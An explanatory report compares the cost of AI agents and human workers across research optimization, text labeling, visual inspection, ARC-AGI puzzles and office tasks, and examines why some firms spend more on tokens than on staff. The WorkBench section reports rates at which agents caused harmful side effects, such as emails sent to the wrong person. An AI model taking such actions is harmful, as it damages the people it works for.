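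Agents with far more computing power have beaten the human record on another track of the contest, where the aim is to train the model in fewer steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The runs used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $35,000 even at $2.50 an hour, though the company used chips that were otherwise idle.

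### How far to trust the human price

METR considers its figure of $2,500 per 1% very uncertain and probably too low. The figure leaves out the published research that contributors built on and most of the time they spent thinking between records. One contributor estimated that background work at about 500 hours over a year, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records in the interviews. The AI judge's estimates for individual records were also unreliable, and it estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken 40.

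METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with lower and higher human prices:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Making human work ten times as expensive makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. With this much uncertainty, the horizon in dollars is not very informative by itself. The shape of the agent's curve is more informative, and it doesn't depend on the human price. Dividing each horizon by the human price shows that Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent $3,300, and further spending added only about 0.1 percentage points.

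### Low branches and high branches

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this stall. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can only reach the low branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is:

apples left = λ × e^(−a × A − h × H) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h × H)

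Here A and H are the amounts spent on the agent and the human, and a and h are the rates at which they find apples. The agent's spending appears only in the term for the low branches, so no amount of it can clear the high ones.

Suppose half the apples are low, and the picking rate per $1,000 is 0.5 for the agent and 0.1 for the person. With $5,000, the agent picks 46% of the apples and the person 39%. With $10,000, the agent picks only 50%, while the person picks 63%, so running a successful agent twice doesn't double the gain. The best split of $10,000 is about $2,800 for the agent and the rest for the person, and together they pick 70%.

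The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before it, because other agents may have already made many of the improvements it could find. Record 78 included several earlier AI contributions, so the NanoGPT horizons are probably shorter than they would have been on code that only people had improved. When a new AI model can find harder improvements, progress is cheap again for a while, then stalls.

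In earlier experiments, AI agents also started fast and stalled early. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents and people with doctoral training in machine learning tried to reproduce the results of research papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues note that agents also led humans early and then fell behind on RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks.

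PaperBench's chart measures effort in hours, but a comparison in dollars favors the AI more. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400, or $33 an hour. If the humans cost $100 an hour, their work had cost about $2,400 by the time they overtook o1. Since o1 gained little after its first hour, which cost about $33, its expenditure horizon would be somewhere near $2,400 per paper.

The robot's fixed reach is a simplification, and newer agents don't always stall. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for optimizing the software and hardware systems that AI runs on, measured how much agents improved in the second half of their budget. Among runs that had made some progress by halfway, the median gain was about 3%, but 33 of all 150 runs gained more than 10%. In nine of 12 comparisons, giving one agent the whole budget also beat splitting it between several short runs and keeping the best one.

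### TasteVal, where the curves didn't cross

METR's experiment left out models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, which came out at about the same time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model or human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

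Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, including chips and all the AI agents involved. The 24 human experts cost an average of $9,123, with their time priced at $119 an hour. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted score against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts and cost less throughout. The curves never crossed within the budgets tested, so they found no expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human becomes the better buy.

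This comparison favors the humans in one respect, because Opus 5.5's curve is the median of six runs, while the human curve is the best attempt at each task. With an average of three experts per task, finding that best attempt cost about $27,000.

Opus 4.8 stalled at about 1.5% on NanoGPT, but on TasteVal it matched the experts' final scores on average, for about $290 per attempt. The type of problem probably explains much of the difference. TasteVal's tasks were new, whereas contributors had been optimizing NanoGPT for nearly two years. An agent may therefore be a much better buy at the start of a project than near the end.

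TasteVal's tasks also suit AI because a quick, reliable test scores each result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, it used computing time about half as efficiently. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. The results also provide little evidence about finding new ideas, because none of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified introduced a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

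### Measures that work without a crossing point

| Measure | What it gives | If the AI wins at every budget |
|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent matches a person | Has no finite value |
| Cost saving | The most a buyer can save before switching to a person | May never reach a maximum, and has no value for results no person has reached |
| Cost ratio at a fixed score | AI cost divided by human cost for the same result | Works for any score a person has reached |
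| Score at a fixed budget | The result that a given amount buys | Works |
| Cost of the next improvement | What another 1% costs | Works |

The cost ratio for ordinary tasks also works at a fixed score, but the buyer has to specify the score. In the invented example, the agent costs a quarter as much as the engineer for a 4% speedup, half as much for 8%, and the same for 16%. On the TasteVal tasks where Opus 5.5 ends with a higher score than the best expert, its cost ratio at the expert's score is about 0.03 or less, based on average costs.

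Jaffe and Sherburn mainly use a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a score divided by the computing time the model needed. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure suits a laboratory whose chips are scarcer than its staff, but it ignores wages and token prices, so it greatly understates how much cheaper Opus 5.5 is than the expert.

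A direct comparison with the best expert also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's score. TasteVal therefore reports final scores separately, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 averages 1.14, so its lead in score is much smaller than its advantage in cost.

Once an agent beats every human result, nobody knows what a person would charge to match it. The buyer can still compare the price of the next improvement with its value.

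### People and AI working together

Most researchers who use AI give it only part of a problem. In theory, the curve for a human working with an agent should lie above the curves for either alone, since the human can give the agent whatever it does more cheaply and do the rest. But The Decoder notes that METR's earlier work sometimes found people doing worse with AI than without it, so the combined curve has to be measured.

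METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting an AI model, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 is the better choice if using it costs less than $540 extra. The pilot didn't measure how much either model adds to a person working alone, because both groups had AI.

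The "human" curves in other studies include some AI help. PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. TasteVal's experts had to design experiments without AI, but an AI agent wrote their code. These studies therefore don't cleanly measure what people can do alone or what they could do with all the AI help available.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* simulates software teams and finds that those combining developers with medium or highly capable agents cost less than human-only teams in almost every scenario. With capable agents, developers spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs, while the agents mostly built features and looked for faults. At realistic development speeds, most of the money still went to developers. The findings depend on assumptions about how many bugs agents introduce, and a real team's results could differ a lot.

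TasteVal's prices show why the missing measurement of joint work matters. A $282 run of Opus 5.5 adds only 3% to the cost of a $9,123 expert, so even a small improvement could justify it. A buyer who starts with Opus 5.5 and adds the expert pays about 33 times as much, so the expert's improvement to the result would have to be worth another $9,123.

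## How has the cost gap changed since 2020 in different kinds of work?

AI of a given quality has become far cheaper over the past few years, but AI usually cost less than human labor as soon as it was good enough to use. This was true in text labeling and much software work. Two clear exceptions are vision systems that a firm has to build for itself and a set of abstract puzzles that an OpenAI model first solved at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

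### Text labeling

Researchers and companies pay people to sort texts into categories, for example to train software or to count how often newspapers discuss a topic. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave this work to GPT-3.5 Turbo and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. Both used the same instructions to label tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation.

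Each label from the model cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price, which implies that a label from a crowd worker cost about $0.09. At those prices, labeling all 6,183 texts once would cost about $560 with crowd workers and less than $19 with the model.

The model also agreed with trained annotators about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Some of that lead may come from how the crowd work was organized. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues followed best practice with 415 workers and combined their labels. The crowd reached 81.5% accuracy on passages from scholarly articles, and GPT-4 reached 83.6%, so AI's main advantage over a well-run crowd was its price. Combining the crowd's labels with GPT-4's raised accuracy to 87.5%, so paying people can still make sense when a few points of accuracy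 matter.

Cheap labels can also be inaccurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly labeled only 59% of the tweets from 2023 on the yes-or-no question of whether they concerned content moderation. A researcher can measure this accuracy only by having people label a sample, and even 200 crowd labels would cost $18, about as much as the model's labels for the whole collection.

The price has probably fallen further since 2023. In a 2026 test of office tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 cost less than a fifth as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo and completed more than twice as many tasks. If the same price difference applied to labeling, a label would cost about $0.0006, saving only another $15 on the 6,183 texts. Switching from people to AI saved far more.

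### Visual inspection and the 23% figure

The price of running a model matters much less when a firm first has to build the system. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much visual work, such as checking products for defects, would be cheaper for US firms to automate. From a government database of nearly 20,000 job tasks, they picked 420 that a vision system might be able to do. They then asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker has to be.

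For each task and size of firm, they compared two costs over five years, discounting future amounts by 5% a year:

AI cost = building + data and training + maintenance, retraining and running

human cost = pay and benefits × share of the job spent on the task × number of workers

Svanberg and colleagues took their engineering costs from a case study of a six-month AI project that cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They used these costs for every vision task, although the project made predictions from time series, not images. The cost of training data depended on the task and rose steeply with the required accuracy.

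Running the system cost very little by comparison. A suitable chip rented for $0.34 an hour, or $0.40 after allowing for idle time. Svanberg and colleagues budgeted one hour of chip time for every hour a person would have worked. This greatly overstates the cost, since the chip could classify nearly 14,000 images a second.

In one study's example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That checking costs about $14,400 a year in wages. By the study's method, a vision system would cost about $240 a year to run, but its engineering would cost $2.87 million over five years. The bakers' checking costs about $65,000 over the same period, so the AI would be about 44 times as expensive.

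The next table shows how many such bakers a firm would need before the system paid for itself. The first row leaves out the cost of data and computing, so the true number is higher. The second is a "bare-bones" scenario from the study, with a small engineering team and free data and computing. The third is the most the five-baker bakery could afford.

| System | Cost over five years | Yearly wages needed to break even | Bakers needed |
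|---|---|---|---|
| Full engineering project | $2.87 million | $631,000 | 219 |
| Bare-bones project | $723,000 | $159,000 | 55 |
| Cheapest useful system for the bakery | $65,000 | $14,400 | 5 |

Few firms have enough people doing the same visual task to justify the fixed cost of automating it. Svanberg and colleagues found that tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay for vision work were worth automating if each firm had its own system. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, the 23% would rise to 88%, because savings on many more workers' pay would cover the same fixed cost.

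The 23% is fairly stable under different assumptions. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time raised it to at most 33%, and the bare-bones scenario raised it only to 49%. The estimate is weaker for the about 40% of tasks that required more than 95% accuracy, because the researchers had no cost data for systems that accurate and had to extrapolate.

### What the 23% figure doesn't cover

Many reports treated the figure as if it applied to AI in general. Fortune (2024) presented it alongside ChatGPT and fears about jobs, and TradingView's headline, *MIT/IBM study reveals humans are still more ‘economically attractive’ workers than AI*, doesn't mention computer vision. Even the university's own account, MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024), extended the result to a quarter of "tasks–and jobs."

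The 23% is a share of the pay for vision tasks, which make up 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, so the part worth automating is about 0.4% of all pay in those businesses. The figure also assumes that each firm develops its own system at roughly 2023 prices. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT is cheaper than a person at drafting a letter, because a firm can use ChatGPT without spending $1.8 million to build it. However, the paper did give the press some reason to apply the result more broadly. Its abstract draws conclusions about job losses from AI in general, and its discussion argues that similar economics would apply to language models that need specialized training.

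General-purpose models lower the cost of automation most when they can do a visual task without extra training. The bakery would then need a camera, setup and a subscription, and would save money if these cost less than $65,000 over five years. The developer also spreads the model's cost over all its customers, much as costs are spread in the study's economy-wide system. For tasks that such a model can already do, 88% is probably a better guide than 23%.

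Other tasks still need a firm's own data. In one of the researchers' case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photos of broken ones. The researchers doubted that a general model would ever be trained on enough examples. That shortage may matter less now that models can compare a photo with catalog pictures the firm supplies.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, allows for automating only part of a task. It estimates that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the level of individual firms, mostly through partial automation. The two studies model the decision differently, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that vision AI has become less worthwhile. Li and colleagues accept that off-the-shelf models are good enough for some tasks. But for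 many others, going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so it is cheaper to leave the hard cases to people.

### Puzzles at $4,560 each

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 became the first AI model to do well on the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which runs the test, had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

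The early model, o3-preview, solved 75.7% of the puzzles at $26 per puzzle when it made six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, over 900 times the human price. The extra attempts cost about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. A single attempt used about 56,000 tokens and cost about $4.50, close to what a person charged, so the high cost came from the number of attempts.

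These prices are estimates, because OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3-preview. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a release-day cost of $6,677 for one run on 400 puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize later used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and then $80 per million tokens. Its page still lists $66,772 for the same run, apparently at the o1-pro price, though $80 per million would give about $8,900. At the o1-pro price, the 1,024-attempt setting would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle. Even at the release-day price, both settings cost several times as much as a person.

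The cost then fell very quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those from the forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The last column divides each cost by $5.

| Model | Date | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
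| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

From the first row to the last, the cost fell about 228,000-fold in 19 months, while the score rose slightly. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold drop from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts, so the 228,000-fold figure does not measure a fall in the price of computing. At a score of about 75%, where o3-preview needed only six attempts, the cost fell about 53-fold in 11 months.

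People don't solve every puzzle either. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average Mechanical Turk worker solved 77% of one set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried another set scored 97% and 98%. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 77% of the time, a correct answer costs about $6.50, which makes little difference to the ratios.

A more serious problem is that developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, and Vahdati and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in later models comes from better reasoning and how much from such preparation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's model solves only 61.4% of the puzzles, though at $0.04 per puzzle.

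### Office tasks at a hundredth of the cost

Prices have also fallen a long way for routine office work. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on 690 requests in a simulated office with an email inbox, a calendar and a customer database. A typical request is to check whether website traffic has grown by a certain amount and, if so, schedule a meeting. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best agent ran on GPT-4 and completed 43% of the tasks. The 2026 results include these six models:

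| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful side effects | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3% | 38.7% | $0.016 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | $0.076 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 |

Qwen3.5 scores higher than GPT-4 originally did, at about a hundredth of the cost. Part of the improvement in scores since 2024 comes from corrections to the benchmark. These raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% in a rerun, which is still well below Qwen3.5's. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may also have been trained on them. The costs are upper estimates because they leave out discounts for cached text.

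Styles and Miller don't give a cost for human work. At the US median wage of $24.51 an hour, the 35.5 cents that Fable 5 costs would pay a person for 52 seconds, and many of these requests would probably take a person longer. GPT-4 Turbo's 30.7 cents would pay for 45 seconds, so even this older model was probably cheaper than a person on the tasks it got right.

A cheaper model can cost more overall if its harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, are expensive to fix. Fable 5 costs about 35 cents more per task than Qwen3.5 but causes harm in 19.5 fewer tasks per hundred. It is therefore the better choice if fixing a harmful action costs more than about $1.80 on average, or about four and a half minutes of work at the median wage. This estimate ignores the value of the additional tasks that Fable 5 completes.

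### Falling prices and expensive new abilities

The ratio of AI costs to human wages can fall because AI gets cheaper or because wages rise, but wages change too slowly to matter much. A hundredfold fall in AI costs between March 2024 and June 2026, the dates of the two WorkBench studies, is about eightfold a year. If wages also rose by 4% a year, the ratio would fall by a factor of 109 instead of 100.

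Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year fits the WorkBench result well. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles show how uneven the fall can be. If the AI's cost ratio is r and its price falls by a factor of f each year, it becomes as cheap as a person after:

years = log(r) / log(f)

At Epoch's rates of decline, the cost per puzzle would have taken 9 to 12 months to fall from $26 to the human price of $5, and three to four years to fall there from $4,560. Opus 4.6 beat o3-preview's higher score for less than $5 per puzzle within about 14 months. Prices can fall much faster than usual when the first successful method was very wasteful.

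The cost of the best available performance, by contrast, has hardly changed in WorkBench, where Fable 5 costs only about 16% more per task than GPT-4 Turbo. But developers and testers also move on to harder work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where runs can cost much more.

ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, is another expensive test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it for a total of $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the same reasoning effort, it scored 54.8% and cost $40,705 in a simpler setup that let it keep only its own notes between moves. Raising the reasoning effort in the simpler setup from medium to maximum increased the computing per move but cut the total cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

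Whether a new ability starts out expensive depends partly on how the developer achieves it. As Toby Ord explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a developer pays for most of a longer training run once, but getting the same improvement by having the model think for longer adds a cost to every use. He estimates that using longer thinking in place of a tenfold increase in early training makes each use ten times as expensive. A system that might have cost $1 an hour could then cost $10,000 an hour at first, and employers would adopt it only as the price fell. This is roughly what happened with o3-preview, though the puzzles took about a year to become cheap to solve.

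### From unable to cheaper

The table brings together the comparisons for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Earliest comparison | Cost ratio then | Latest AI price | Cost ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text labeling, per label | 2023: under $0.003 against about $0.09 | 0.03 | Not researched here | Not researched here |
| Visual inspection, per hour | 2023 prices: $0.40 to run against $24 for a baker | 0.02 to run, about 44 with engineering at a small bakery | Not researched here | Not researched here |
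| Abstract puzzles, per puzzle | December 2024: $26 to $4,560 against $5 | 5 to 912 | July 2026: $0.02 | 0.004 |
| Office tasks, per task | GPT-4 Turbo: $0.31, no human price | Unknown | Qwen3.5: $0.003 | Unknown |
| Transcription, translation and legal document review | Not researched here | Not researched here | Not researched here | Not researched here |

A language model capable of labeling text has probably never cost more than a crowd worker. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already about 30 times cheaper in 2023, and a much weaker model wouldn't have been worth using at any price. Successful runs by software agents cost about 3% as much as human labor even when AI could manage only tasks lasting minutes. In both kinds of work, employers were waiting for AI to become good enough, because a short run never cost much compared with a wage.

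On the puzzles, by contrast, AI went through all three stages in about two years. GPT-4o solved only 5% of them in 2024. At the end of that year, o3-preview solved most of them, but for far more than a person charged. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could match o3-preview's lower score for a tenth of the human price.

Counting only the price of running a model can leave out the expense of reviewing and redoing its work. On GDPval's professional tasks, GPT-4o's runs cost only cents, but with that expense included, using it cost more than having an expert work alone. Later models cost less than the expert because more of their drafts were usable.

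## Why do some firms spend more on AI than on staff?

Most of the AI runs priced so far cost a small fraction of the wage for the same work. Yet in 2026, several people at technology firms said they were spending more on AI than on employees. Enough cheap runs can add up to such a bill, but some of the spending also goes to things that don't replace an employee's work.

### The accounts from 2026

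Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at the chip company Nvidia, gave the most widely repeated account. He said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees," according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). The article doesn't say what the computing was for.

Other accounts describe spending on AI tokens. In The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column, Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, said he probably spends more than his salary on Anthropic's Claude, which his employer pays for. Swan AI, a four-person startup, had a $113,000 bill in one month, according to 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees*.

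The AI training company Mercor spends more on tokens for its internal agents than on its employees, according to its CEO, Brendan Foody (*Mercor CEO Says It Now Spends More on AI Tokens*, 2026). But Mercor had only about 300 employees in late 2025, and the comparison probably excludes the network of outside experts it relies on.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best-documented figures. By mid-August, the median member of the company's research staff was using over $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 a day.

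Uber never said that AI cost more than its staff, though news stories often mention it alongside these cases. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, according to Rogelberg's *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set that budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. According to Quartz (2026), the share of Uber's engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from about a third in February to 84% in March, and a typical engineer's use cost $150 to $250 a month. That is less than 1% of the roughly $27,500 a month that Uber's median US engineer gets in pay and stock.

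Uber then limited each employee's spending to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two tools up to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of median pay.

### What most firms spend

The payments company Ramp tracks card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month on AI, about the price of one chatbot subscription. The top 10% spend $611 and the top 1% spend $7,449. Ramp concludes that very few firms, if any, spend as much on AI per employee as an engineer earns.

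Even these figures probably overstate what firms pay for AI labor. Ramp's totals include rented chips and other infrastructure, as TechInformed notes, and its customers use more technology than the average firm.

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed US executives in March for *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026). More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in all of 2026. The average was $2,068, including hardware, training and IT support. That is about 2% of what private employers spend on a full-time employee.

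The firms that spend extreme amounts on AI still matter to its developers. The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Fortune (2026).

### How a low cost ratio can produce a large bill

Suppose an employee costs w per hour, and AI work costs r × w per hour-equivalent, where r is the cost ratio. If the employee commissions n hour-equivalents during each hour at work, the firm pays w for the employee and n × r × w for the AI. Dividing the second by the first gives:

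AI bill / payroll = r × n

Woodruff's median cost ratio for successful software runs is about 3%. At that ratio, a firm's AI bill equals its payroll only if each employee commissions about 33 hours' worth of human work from AI per hour worked. Paying for failed runs lowers this number to about 17 if failures raise the ratio to 6%, and to fewer than six if they raise it to 18%.

The next table compares some of the 2026 figures with the loaded wage of a median US developer, about $93 an hour or $16,100 a month. The last column shows how much work each employee would commission if all the money went on agent runs at a 3% cost ratio.

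| Who is spending | AI spending per person | Share of a developer's loaded wage | Hour-equivalents per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm on Ramp | $11.38 a month | 0.07% | 0.02 |
| Typical Uber engineer | $150–$250 a month | 1–2% | 0.3–0.5 |
| Top 10% of firms on Ramp | $611 a month | 4% | 1.3 |
| Uber's limit for two tools | $3,000 a month | 19% | 6 |
| Top 1% of firms on Ramp | $7,449 a month | 46% | 15 |
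| Median OpenAI researcher | $600 a day | 81% | 27 |
| Swan AI | $28,250 a month | 175% | 58 |

The numbers near the bottom represent more work than anyone could check. At GDPval's review times, a person reviewing full time could check, each hour, AI output that would have taken a person about 3.7 hours to produce. If AI costs 3% of human wages for the same work, producing that output would cost only 11% of the reviewer's pay. If a firm's token bill is as large as its payroll, either people don't check most of the output, or the firm pays far more than 3%, or much of the spending doesn't go toward finished work.

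### Experiments, replaced staff and extra work

Catanzaro's bill is probably mostly for research computing. The commentary *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) points out that his team does research on advanced models, so its computing bill would naturally exceed its payroll. This is an outsider's reading, but it fits his job. Training an experimental model doesn't replace an hour of a researcher's time, so the bill can't be used to compare the costs of AI and humans doing the same work. Similarly, an airline can spend more on fuel than on pilots, but pilots can't replace fuel. Rogelberg nevertheless presents the quote as evidence that AI costs more than human workers, and supports it with the MIT study of vision systems that firms build for themselves.

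Swan AI says it is replacing staff, and its chief executive describes part of the bill as the company's sales, engineering, support and legal teams. The $113,000 would pay for about seven median developers. At a 3% cost ratio, it would buy as much AI work as about 230 of them could do. A four-person startup wouldn't have hired 230 people, so either its cost ratio is far above 3% or most of the tokens go on work it would never have paid people to do.

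Spending on tokens can also displace staff even when AI doesn't do their work. According to Quartz, Uber's chief executive said the company was slowing hiring to offset its AI spending. Across the economy, though, the effect looks small so far. The executives in Barrero and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce their demand for workers with degrees by 0.8% over the following year, and for those without by 1.1%.

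Firms naturally ask for more work when it costs less. If a developer costs $93 an hour, it makes sense to assign only work worth at least that much. An agent at 3% of that price does an hour's worth of the developer's work for $2.79, so it can be worth asking for three versions of a feature and throwing two away. The discarded versions might have taken a person days to write, but nobody would have paid a person to write them, so counting them as replaced labor would greatly exaggerate the savings.

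Total spending on AI can rise as prices fall, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites the consultancy Bain's finding that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Spending therefore rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. The tools also improved, so lower prices don't explain all of the growth in use. Some of the extra use is for simple tasks. In leaked audio described by Cox (2026), in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, the consulting firm Accenture names converting PDFs into presentation slides as a big source of token use.

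### Tokenmaxxing

Some of the spending was waste. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, usually because an employer treats token use as a sign of productivity. Uber ranked its engineers by how much they used AI tools, and Meta and Microsoft had similar leaderboards.

Gergely Orosz interviewed engineers at several of these companies for *The Pulse*. To avoid seeming to use AI too little, one Microsoft engineer asked it questions already answered in the documentation and had it prototype features he never meant to build. Salesforce set a minimum expected spend of $170 a month, and some of its developers had agents build things unrelated to their jobs. At Meta, where employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, engineers described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. Meta's leaderboard came down soon after the press reported on it.

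Estimates of what this cost vary widely. Orosz calculates that Meta's tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or about $15 per million tokens, though he expects Meta got a large discount. Businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million in March, probably because much of what agents read is cheap cached text. At that price, Meta's bill would have been about $69 million, or roughly $800 for each of its 85,000 employees. Meta did waste tokens, but the $900 million figure could overstate the cost of that waste more than tenfold.

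A simulation in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) suggests that using extra tokens doesn't improve the work. Agents told to use as many tokens as possible cost far more than agents told to get correct results cheaply, and did slightly worse on the tasks. The simulation tests the incentive at its most extreme, since real employees have more sensible reasons for using tokens.

### What OpenAI's researchers get for their tokens

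OpenAI's figures are more informative because they come with some data on results. The median researcher's spending rose from $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz, to over $600 by mid-August. These figures use API prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models.

In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. This measures running time rather than work done, but it allows a rough estimate of the cost ratio. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940. Dividing by 24.8 hours of running time gives at least $38 per agent-hour. If agents work five times as fast as people, an hour's worth of human work costs about $8, or 8% of a median developer's loaded wage. The share would be smaller for an OpenAI researcher, whose pay is probably much higher.

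Some of this work clearly replaces human help. OpenAI's researchers post less often in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped its office hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though the company had more chips to run them on.

Agents still need a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. All of these tasks succeeded, so Tunguz misreads the figure when he calls it a "50% scrap rate." The interventions take researchers' time, which the token bill doesn't include. OpenAI expects its overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, and it gives no figure for how much faster its research goes.

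### Poor value or high demand?

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the company's rising AI token use with, for example, 25% more useful features for customers. Without that connection, he said, it becomes harder to justify spending on tokens instead of staff.

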